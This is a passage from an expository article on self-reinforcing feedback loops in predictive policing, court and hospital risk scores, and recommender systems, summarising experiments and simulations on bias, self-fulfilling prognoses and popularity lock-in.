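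Officers who predict crime without software make similar mistakes. González and colleagues asked 182 captains in Colombia's national police which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime, and let them look up the reporting rates. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In one version of the experiment, choosing a neighbourhood made its crime more likely to be recorded in the next round. When reporting was unequal from the start, 37% of the captains got stuck in a self-reinforcing overestimate of crime in the better-reported areas. These preliminary draft findings suggest that switching off the software would not remove the problem.

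### Evidence from police on patrol

The main randomised evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, which tested the algorithm between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the arrests from these tests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Every day, each division's officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. The map's source, either the algorithm or a police analyst, was chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which it was. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

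The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and the other days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. But reported crime was also about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes, so arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

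The null result doesn't rule out a moderate difference, because officers made few arrests in the boxes. In the Southwest division, which had the most, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76% in the algorithm's (158 of 208). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but a real effect could also produce it. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, also had a financial interest in the answer. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that the two co-founded PredPol and served as directors.

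The trial could not test long-run feedback, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions. Crimes that officers discovered on an algorithm day went into records that both the analyst and the algorithm could use later. Any gradual drift towards certain neighbourhoods would have affected both maps and largely cancelled out of the comparison. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would still be null if arrests were equally biased under both maps.

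A natural experiment gives better evidence on how patrols affect the records. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people where PredPol changed its inputs in November 2019. Officers began receiving boxes based on a longer list of crimes, but the software kept calculating the old boxes in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes that they would have received without the change.

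Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%, and did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunshots roughly doubled, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Traffic incidents also rose, but the increase was only marginally significant. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars actually went, so these are the effects of telling officers to patrol a box, whether or not they did.

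The feedback therefore differed by type of crime. The forecast used gunshot calls, so their increase would raise a box's ranking and bring officers back. Burglaries and robberies fell, which would lower the ranking and send officers elsewhere. Serious crime fell by about five times as much as gunshot calls rose, so if the software counts incidents equally, the loop as a whole was probably correcting. Such correction can go too far. A box may drop off the map because the patrols were working, just as follow-up care made the hospital patients' risk look low. Traffic incidents were not an input in this jurisdiction, but a department that added them could create a reinforcing loop.

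The patrols also widened some racial disparities. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally. The difference was clearer when Jabri included the surrounding boxes. Black people also made up a disproportionate share of the additional traffic arrests. Jabri found no clear disparity in arrests for serious property crime. Racial disparities in arrests can therefore widen even where the forecasts correct themselves.

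Jabri's data also show that the original forecast kept sending officers back to a small group of boxes, but selected most boxes only intermittently. Over about nine months, it selected 1,924 different boxes. Almost half of them came up on fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% on more than 100.

Crime can stay high in one place for decades, so a persistent core is not necessarily an error. How much the selected places change also depends on the kind of forecast. For *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) tested two kinds in Pittsburgh. One used a 12-month average of serious violent crime in each box, and its selections covered 1.8% of the city over a year. The other targeted temporary increases above the usual level and covered 9%, with the same number of boxes each week. The researchers forecast serious violence partly because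 victims tend to report it whether or not police are nearby. They counted only four arrests during or shortly after more than 24,000 patrols, so officers' own discoveries can have added very little to the records.

### Is it worse than ordinary hot spots policing?

Before predictive software, many departments sent patrols to *hot spots*, places where their maps showed that recent crime was concentrated. Those maps depend on the same records as the software, so the practical question is whether the software makes the feedback worse than the maps did.

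In a simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with smoothed maps of past crime, using either the last month of data or a longer history that began with a full year. The simulation used real crime records and covered 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. The researchers varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes, which gave eight scenarios.

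On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime. But its inequalities tended to grow during the simulation. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each gap widened.

| Gap | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, longer history |
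|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods, patrols relative to crime | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in the share of patrols, which usually grew fastest with the one-month map. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer in the short term but could become less fair than hot spots policing over a longer period than they simulated.

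The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all types of crime, they shifted towards White ones in most scenarios. Some racial gaps narrowed for a while because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, and the gaps might have widened again later.

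Real crime patterns also changed during those 300 days, so feedback may not explain all of the growth. The simulation gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues identified. It also assumes that patrols never deter crime. If patrols in Baltimore reduce serious crime as much as they did in Jabri's study, the simulation probably overstates how fast the gaps would grow.

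Predictive policing tools remain in use. In 2021, Akpinar and colleagues described them as widespread in the United States, Europe, the UK and China. Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the city's law enforcement was relying on AI tools more than before. They recommend that a city simulate any such system on its own crime data before officers use it, which they say Baltimore did not do.

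## Do risk scores in courts and hospitals make themselves come true?

A pretrial risk score forecasts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Hospitals use similar scores to forecast which patients will deteriorate or die. Both kinds of score can help cause or prevent the outcome they forecast.

Suppose a court's tool rates a man as high risk by mistake, and the judge keeps him in jail until his trial. The error can then feed into later scores in four ways:

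- The court never learns how he would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem.
- The tool counts arrests as if they were offences, although arrests also depend on where police patrol.
- He may plead guilty to get out of jail, and the conviction raises his next score.
- Jail may cost him his job or change his life in other ways, so that he commits crimes he would otherwise not have committed.

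When a risk score leads a court to jail a defendant, the score makes its forecast come true only if jail changes his behaviour. A guilty plea raises his next score even if he behaves exactly as before. Researchers have measured how detention affects guilty pleas and later crime, but these are individual steps in the feedback loop, and how much the whole loop amplifies or shrinks an error is unknown.

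### From detention to a guilty plea

Judges tend to detain people who already seem likely to offend, so simply comparing detained and released defendants would exaggerate the harm that detention does. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using the nearly random assignment of defendants to bail judges. Some judges detain more people than others, so whether a defendant goes home can depend on which judge hears the case. Detention significantly raised the chance of conviction, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Detention probably led to more pleas by weakening defendants' bargaining position, since a plea may be the fastest way out of jail.

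The effect also appears in minor cases. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) covers hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released. The researchers controlled for the initial bail amount, the offence, demographics and criminal history, and found that earlier studies with fewer controls had overstated the harm.

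A rough calculation suggests that errors compound slowly along this path. Suppose half of released defendants plead guilty, so a 25% increase brings the rate for detained defendants to 62.5%. Suppose also that one undeserved point on the score raises the chance of detention by 20 percentage points, and that each conviction adds a point. Each new arrest then adds an average of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 points to a one-point error. If old convictions never drop out of the score, each arrest multiplies the error by a gain of 1.025, and an error of one point grows to about 1.28 points after ten arrests. Only the 25% is measured, but the gain would stay close to one under many other assumptions.

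Whether the gain is above or below one depends largely on how long a conviction counts toward the score. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* notes that the three most common US pretrial tools consist mostly of items that cannot change over time, such as criminal history. A tool that ignored convictions after some years would let the error fade for anyone who stayed out of court.

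### From detention to later crime

The studies' findings appear to conflict on whether detention causes crime. Heaton and colleagues found that detained defendants were more likely to commit crimes later, and a further comparison based on the timing of cases supported detention as the cause. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention had no net effect on future crime.

Part of the explanation is that detention prevents crime while the person is in jail but may lead to more crime afterwards. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016), an earlier version of the judge study, reported that detention reduced both crime before trial and missed court dates. If total crime still stayed about the same, crime after the case ended probably rose. People accused of misdemeanours, as in Harris County, tend to spend less time in jail,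 so detention prevents less crime there and a harmful effect afterwards is easier to see.

The designs also measure slightly different things. Comparing judges shows how detention affects defendants judges disagree about, but gives little evidence about those every judge would release or detain. The Harris County comparison covers a wider range of misdemeanour defendants but relies more on the available records to make detained and released defendants comparable.

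A 2017 reform in Harris County later allowed another test by suddenly increasing releases. *Misdemeanor bail reforms in Harris County, Texas had a positive impact* (2022) reports a Quattrone Center study of 517,000 cases from 2015 to 2022. Quick releases rose by 13%, and new prosecutions over the three years after an arrest fell by 6%. This fits the earlier finding that detention leads to crime, although other changes in policing or prosecution during those years could have contributed.

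Prison classification offers a more direct test of a score's effects. US federal prisons use a score to set the security level of an inmate's prison. Inmates just above a cutoff are almost identical to those just below it, but serve their time under harsher conditions. Chen and Shapiro (2007) compared these groups in *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* to estimate the effect of the conditions. Inmates in higher-security prisons were no less likely to reoffend than those in minimum security, and may have been more likely to. If harsher conditions do increase reoffending, a scoring mistake that moves an inmate over the cutoff makes the higher score partly true.

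The samples were small, though, and the claim became weaker between versions. The working paper, *Does Prison Harden Inmates?* (Chen and Shapiro, 2006), had reported significantly more crime after release from harsher prisons. The study also compares two kinds of imprisonment, so it can't show what happens when a court detains someone instead of releasing them.

### Tools that nobody updates

Many court tools are short checklists with fixed weights, which courts adopt ready-made and do not retrain. An individual's record can still grow, but an error in the weights stays the same size (a gain of one). The main danger is that the tool becomes outdated as the world changes.

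Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that risk tools will tend to overestimate risk after bail reform, because data from an older bail system can't reflect the benefits of newer policies, such as text messages that remind people of their court dates. They call the resulting forecasts "zombie predictions". If 20% of a group used to miss court and reminders cut that to 14%, an unchanged tool's estimate is six percentage points too high. Each further improvement makes the overestimate larger.

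The size of the forecasting error depends on how much the reform reduced new prosecutions. If a tool had correctly forecast 50 new prosecutions per 100 defendants in Harris County before the reform, a 6% fall would make its forecast too high by three per 100. The error could be much larger for particular groups. An overestimate of three points matters most to defendants near the threshold for detention.

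Retraining can help when conditions have changed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared versions of a model that predicts which emergency patients will need to be admitted. The original, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, had an average accuracy of 83.0% over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised that to 85.9%.

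Selective labels make this harder for a court, but bail reform supplies some of the missing outcomes because judges release people they would previously have detained. This is large-scale exploration, even if unintended, and a court that keeps the old weights makes no use of what it reveals.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

As in the earlier readmission example, a hospital warning that leads staff to prevent the predicted harm looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the 60 cases. The records then show that only 30 of the flagged patients deteriorated, so the model appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 60%. A more effective treatment would make the model appear even less accurate.

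*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the chance that a patient received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of alarms that seemed correct was roughly 65% below its true value. A hospital that trusted the measured share might abandon a tool that was saving lives.

The proposed remedy is to estimate how many cases the additional treatment prevented and add them back. In the example above, adding 30 prevented cases to the 30 observed ones restores the correct figure of 60%. The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. Without a trial, the hospital has to assume it has measured every important difference between patients who received the treatment and those who didn't.

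One model can also distort the data used to build another. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. When a hospital uses a model that warns of kidney injury, staff save some of the patients it flags, so early signs of kidney trouble become a weaker predictor of death in the hospital's records. In the simulation, a mortality model built on those records lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how often staff follow the warnings and how well treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

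### Prognoses that confirm themselves

Doctors sometimes respond to a bad forecast by giving less treatment, because they expect treatment to be futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects when treatment seems pointless, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival and treats only those with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit.

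The usual measure of accuracy may not reveal the mistake. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
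|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with a good forecast | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. This can happen however accurate the model was on the old data.

van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rising AUC can be good or bad news depending on the previous policy. If a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good forecast, a rise means harm. If it used to treat nobody, the same rise means benefit. Both conclusions reverse when the model directs treatment to patients with a *bad* forecast. These rules assume just two groups of patients and a previous policy that treated them all alike, so they are a warning about AUC more than a practical test.

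A *calibration* check, which compares predicted percentages with actual ones, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, one round is enough to lock in the error. The new model predicts 20%, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and the prediction is now exactly right.

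*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital offers a machine that takes over the work of the lungs only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine and die. The retrained model then gives similar patients a 0% chance. If the machine later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

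Both groups of researchers recommend trials that randomly give the model to some hospitals or care teams and not others, then compare patients' outcomes. These trials provide an outside check because they measure survival directly.

### How often does this happen to real patients?

Doctors withdraw treatment much more often when a prognostic score is bad. Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, examined 12,426 patients in Florida with bleeding in the brain. The ICH score runs from 0 to 6 and is based on the patient's age, level of consciousness, and the size and position of the bleed. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 13% of patients who scored 0 to 2, 58% of those who scored 3 or 4, and 73% of those who scored 5 or 6. Of the patients who died in hospital, 73% had treatment withdrawn.

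These figures can't show that the score caused any deaths, since patients with high scores were also much sicker. Researchers need to know what would have happened to the patients who died if treatment had continued. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to estimate this for 1,431 patients who had died in a Pittsburgh hospital, mostly after doctors withdrew treatment. Three or four specialists usually reviewed each case.

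In 64% of cases, at least one specialist thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital. That is a low threshold, and only 16% of cases met it in every specialist's opinion. In 86%, all the specialists put the chance below 10%. Most of the original forecasts were therefore probably right. However, the specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and their estimates are opinions about an outcome nobody observed.

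Patients whose treatment continues provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. It excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the 101 had recovered well enough to count as a good outcome.

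Single warning signs in the first week were sometimes wrong. Missing eye reflexes wrongly indicated a poor outcome in five of the 29 tested patients who recovered, and brain-wave recordings did so in two of 19. By day 14, no patient with two or more bad signs recovered well. Only 16 patients were in this group, so a true recovery rate of 10% would still have produced no recoveries nearly one time in five. But Goetze and colleagues cite two larger studies, from South Korea and Italy, that also found no false alarms when two signs both indicated a poor outcome, in settings where doctors did not usually withdraw treatment.

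The excluded patients had signs at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care. This suggests that doctors in these hospitals rarely withdrew treatment from someone who would have recovered. Elsewhere, timing may be a bigger problem. Goetze and colleagues note that doctors often withdraw treatment between three and ten days after a cardiac arrest, when a single bad sign can still be misleading and some patients who will recover have not yet woken up.

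## Do recommender systems drift away from what people want?

A *recommender system* chooses which videos, songs, products or posts to show each person, and in what order. The company then retrains it on what people clicked, watched or bought. But people can click only on what the system showed them, and they click more on items near the top. The records therefore mix what people like with what was easy to find. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt named this mixture algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017).

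In simulations, recommender systems often steer people gradually towards whatever is popular or extreme, as critics fear. Experiments with real platforms and real people have found much less drift. Whether a mistaken ranking corrects itself seems to depend mainly on whether people still see the alternatives.

### How one click can settle a ranking

Suppose a site shows every visitor two new songs that people like equally, and puts the song with more clicks on top. The top song gets two thirds of all clicks just because of its position. If the first click goes to song A, A will then tend to gain two clicks for every one that B gains. B has a 50% chance of catching up at some point, and if it does, both songs are again equally likely to end up permanently on top. A therefore has a 75% chance of ending up there. After 1,000 clicks, one song will usually have about 667 and the other about 333,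 so the first will look twice as good if the site judges songs by their clicks.

The error stops growing there because the other song keeps the second slot and still gets some clicks. If the site showed only the leader, the other song would get none.

A better song can also get stuck in second place. Suppose 20% of visitors click on A when it is on top and 10% when it is second, while B gets 30% on top and 15% in second. Once A has a comfortable lead, B collects 15 clicks per 100 visitors against A's 20, so it falls further behind. Because the second slot halves a song's clicks, B would have to be more than twice as good as A to overtake it.

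Ranking mistakes are hardest to correct near the top of a list, because the advantage of being one place higher shrinks further down. Chaney and colleagues assume that the attention an item gets in place *n* is proportional to *n*^−0.8, which approximates click rates that other researchers have observed. By that formula, an item in second place must be 74% more appealing than the item in first to draw as many clicks, while an item in 41st place needs to be only 2% more appealing than the one in 40th.

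### What the simulations assume

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one new item based on its rank and a fairly accurate idea of how much they would like it. The researchers compared several kinds of recommender with an ideal one that ranked items by each user's true taste.

Recommenders trained only once made similar users' choices slightly more alike than the ideal system did, but the difference soon disappeared. When the recommenders were retrained in every round, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in usefulness. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally also made choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour. This doesn't prove that the similarity caused the loss, since people with unusual tastes may be harder to serve in any case.

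Unlike these simulated users, those in Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues' *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) had no way to pass over a high-ranked item that they didn't want. The researchers began with a million real film ratings from 6,040 people and ran 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining. In each round, a simulated user picked a film from the recommended list with a probability that depended only on its rank. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell.

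This result depends on users accepting what they are shown. Mansoury and colleagues calculate that if *K* new choices join *D* old ones, and the new choices are more popular by an amount θ, the average popularity in the data rises by

$$\frac{K\,\theta}{D+K}$$

With a million old ratings and 6,000 new ones, each round closes about 0.6% of the gap between the old data and the recommendations. A platform that trained only on recent data would move much faster. But if users skipped the popular items on their lists, their new choices might not be more popular than the old ones, and average popularity might not rise.

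The simulation also changed some people's recorded tastes more than others'. Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded preferences moved towards those of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the records changed, not what anyone liked. Recommendations may also have influenced the original ratings, because they came from MovieLens, a site that recommends films to its users. Chaney and colleagues warn that such data favour recommenders similar to the one that helped produce them.

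Researchers often claim that feedback loops make popular items even more popular. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the research, calls the loop "pernicious", but the studies it cites on popularity are simulations too.

Recommendations may change people's tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model this in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They assume that clicking on an item makes a person slightly more interested in it, and that ignoring it makes them slightly less interested. In one version of the model, an interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, an interest of 1 means 73%, and each click or non-click moves the interest by up to 0.01. At the maximum step, a small interest grows on average by about 0.5% each time the system shows the item, so it doubles in roughly 140 showings. Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly broad conditions,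 interest in an item that the system keeps showing forever becomes extreme in one direction or the other.

The direction of the effect depends on an assumption about how clicking changes a person's interest. If each click instead reduced interest slightly, as when someone tires of a song, the gain would be about 0.995 and the person's interest would drift back to the middle.

More accurate recommenders made the problem worse. In the simulations, a system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests narrowed them faster than systems that learned by trial and error, and random recommendations narrowed them slowest. Exploration usually slowed the narrowing, but could also speed it up by finding the most strongly self-reinforcing items. The most reliable remedy in the model was a steady supply of new items, so that the system never had to show any one item too often.

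A system like this always matches what the person wants *now*. It departs only from what they wanted at the start, which isn't necessarily an error. In the model, coming to love jazz through recommendations is the same kind of change as coming to love conspiracy theories.

### What happens on YouTube and X

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots to separate YouTube's influence from viewers' own choices. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One bot then continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations, for example by always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar. The researchers used 125 viewing histories from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right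 videos.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 such videos added roughly one standard deviation. The recommended videos didn't become noticeably more extreme over the 60 steps. Unlike in the simulations, the recommender didn't consistently favour more or less popular videos.

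Old preferences also faded quickly from the recommendations. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, its sidebar looked like a moderate viewer's within about 30 videos, however long its earlier history was. If 95% of the difference had gone by then, the gain was about 0.9 per video. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

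The experiment with bots can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because bots have no tastes. The real viewers had also been using YouTube for some time, so what Hosseinmardi and colleagues count as the viewers' own preferences may partly reflect earlier recommendations. The researchers also note that they compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and that their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change.

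Other audits of YouTube disagree about the direction of any drift. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found a slight increase in extremity as bots followed more recommendations. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports that recommendations for short videos moved from politics towards entertainment. For a viewer who wanted politics, that is also a drift away from what they want, though critics usually describe a different kind.

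*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an analysis of 803,000 recommendations among 257,000 YouTube videos, which found a "richer get richer" effect favouring a small fraction of them. But some videos are better than others, so concentration alone doesn't show how much of the favoured videos' success is a mistake.

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants chose up to five videos in a row. For some participants, three of the four suggestions after each video shared its viewpoint, while others got an even split. The fourth experiment compared sequences of videos that stayed equally extreme with sequences that grew more extreme. The slanted recommendations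 changed what people watched, but the researchers found no substantial effect on participants' political attitudes.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average, which is a weak test of a slow feedback loop. At the gain of 1.005 per video in Jiang and colleagues' model, five videos would enlarge a small difference in interest by 2.5%, too little for a survey to detect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long exposure, or on a small group of susceptible viewers.

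A longer experiment on X did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users in the summer before the 2024 election and used a browser extension to reorder feeds. The extension changed nothing for three days, then spent seven days moving down posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party for some participants and inserting more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

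Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are similar in size to about three years of the rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the changes lasted.

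This demonstrates half of a loop, in which the ranking changes the person. The loop is complete only if that person then clicks differently and so changes the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, against 5.0% in their control group, and those who saw more liked 5.5%, against 4.5% in theirs. Chance could explain both gaps, but a company with millions of users could detect differences too small to detect in an experiment of this size, and a ranking trained on likes would adjust to them.

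Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones. A ranking trained on engagement may therefore promote hostile political posts along with other political ones. If it does, clicks alone won't be enough to detect that people are becoming more hostile.

### What happens to a planted error

In a working recommender, nobody knows exactly which items are more successful than they deserve to be. Researchers can instead make an item look more successful than it is and track what happens to it.

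In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts describe an experiment on a website where 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They let a chart of 48 songs develop and then turned it upside down, so that the most popular song was at the bottom, with the lowest download count, and the least popular was at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

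van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places, the swap had promoted the worse song, as judged by people who saw no download counts. In all 20 pairs, the better song's share of downloads then began to recover, and in most it soon overtook the worse one in new downloads. The best song had to climb from the very bottom of the list. Among the second half of participants after the swap, it beat the worst song by 99 downloads to 58 in one version of the chart, but by only 75 to 74 in the other.

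The two accounts are compatible because the experiment ended before the correction was complete. A song with an undeserved lead can gain many real downloads before the lead disappears.

Ordering the songs by popularity may have slowed the correction. In two earlier experiments on the same kind of site, with no false counts, eight separate groups of participants each developed their own chart. Van de Rijt correlated each chart's order with the order chosen by people who saw no counts, where a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. The table shows the average correlation across the eight groups, next to the correlation he found for people who chose without counts, which is below 1 because of chance.

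| How participants saw the songs | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads | People who saw no counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most popular first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When songs were listed in random order, the influence of early luck had almost gone by the second half. When the most popular songs were listed first, a noticeable gap remained, and in one of the eight groups the match with quality got worse. The page layout also differed between the two experiments, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

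van de Rijt gives a simple test for lock-in. A worse option keeps its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its current share. Suppose 15% of people would choose it on their own, but by accident 95% of the first choosers did. If newcomers split the difference between their own taste and the crowd, 55% of them will choose it. That is still a majority, but the option's share falls, so the next people feel less pressure to follow.

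Earlier experiments on imitation passed this test easily. In one, using real crowdfunding projects, those given four planted donations attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one. The planted money didn't noticeably increase the number of projects that reached their goal.

van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to watch the whole correction. He asked 5,068 people to choose between two options on seven questions, such as which wallpaper or piece of music they preferred. On their own, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option. He gave that option a false lead of about 93% of the votes. The first 100 people were split roughly evenly, later ones favoured the better option, and it ended up ahead on all seven questions.

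The result changed in another version, where popularity also determined which options people could see. Each person saw only the choices of two earlier participants picked at random, and if both had chosen the same option, the newcomer had to take it too. When 93% of earlier participants had chosen the worse option, 86% of newcomers had to take it, and only about 13% saw both options and could choose. If 40% of those who could choose picked the worse option, its share among newcomers would be 91.7%, compared with 40% if everyone could choose. The worse option locked in on two of the seven questions, where it got 54% and 55% of the choices.

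A recommender that shows mostly popular items resembles this second version, because people can't choose less popular items they never see, even if they would be willing to.

False praise can outlast false criticism, however. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) planted votes on comments at a news site. Other users corrected the false downvotes, but the false upvotes had a lasting effect on the comments' scores. A likely reason is that readers think a negative score on a good comment is unfair, so they upvote it. Few readers would object to one extra point, and some probably add a vote because others seem to like the comment.

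This is the reverse of the restaurant example, in which undeserved bad impressions last because people stay away. Readers could correct a false downvote only if they still saw the comment, so on a site that hides comments with negative scores, the false downvotes would probably be the ones to last.

### Exploration, position correction and their costs

The site with two songs could find out whether B is better by putting it on top for one visitor in 20. The site needs roughly 300 such visitors to tell a click rate of 30% from one of 20%, or about 6,000 visitors in total. If B is better, permanently moving it to the top raises clicks from 35 to 40 per 100 visitors. If the better song was already on top, the site loses about 0.6% of its clicks during the experiment.

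A popular page can collect that evidence quickly, but a song with 100 visitors a month would need five years. Exploration therefore works worst for niche items, which popularity bias harms most.

With *position correction*, the site divides each item's clicks by the amount of attention its position attracts, and doesn't have to change what anyone sees. In the first example, one song's 667 clicks in a slot with twice the attention count the same as the other song's 333. Ensign and colleagues' correction for police patrols uses the same principle. In a preliminary test of such weighting, Chaney and colleagues found that it could make recommendations more useful and users' choices less alike at the same time.

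The correction adds noise. If attention falls with position *n* as *n*^−0.8, a click in tenth place counts 6.3 times as much as a click in first place, so a few accidental clicks can lift a poor item. The correction also can't help an item that the system has never shown. A company usually has to swap some items at random to measure how much attention each position attracts, so it still needs some exploration. It must also log what it showed and where, which Chaney and colleagues recommend as a minimum.

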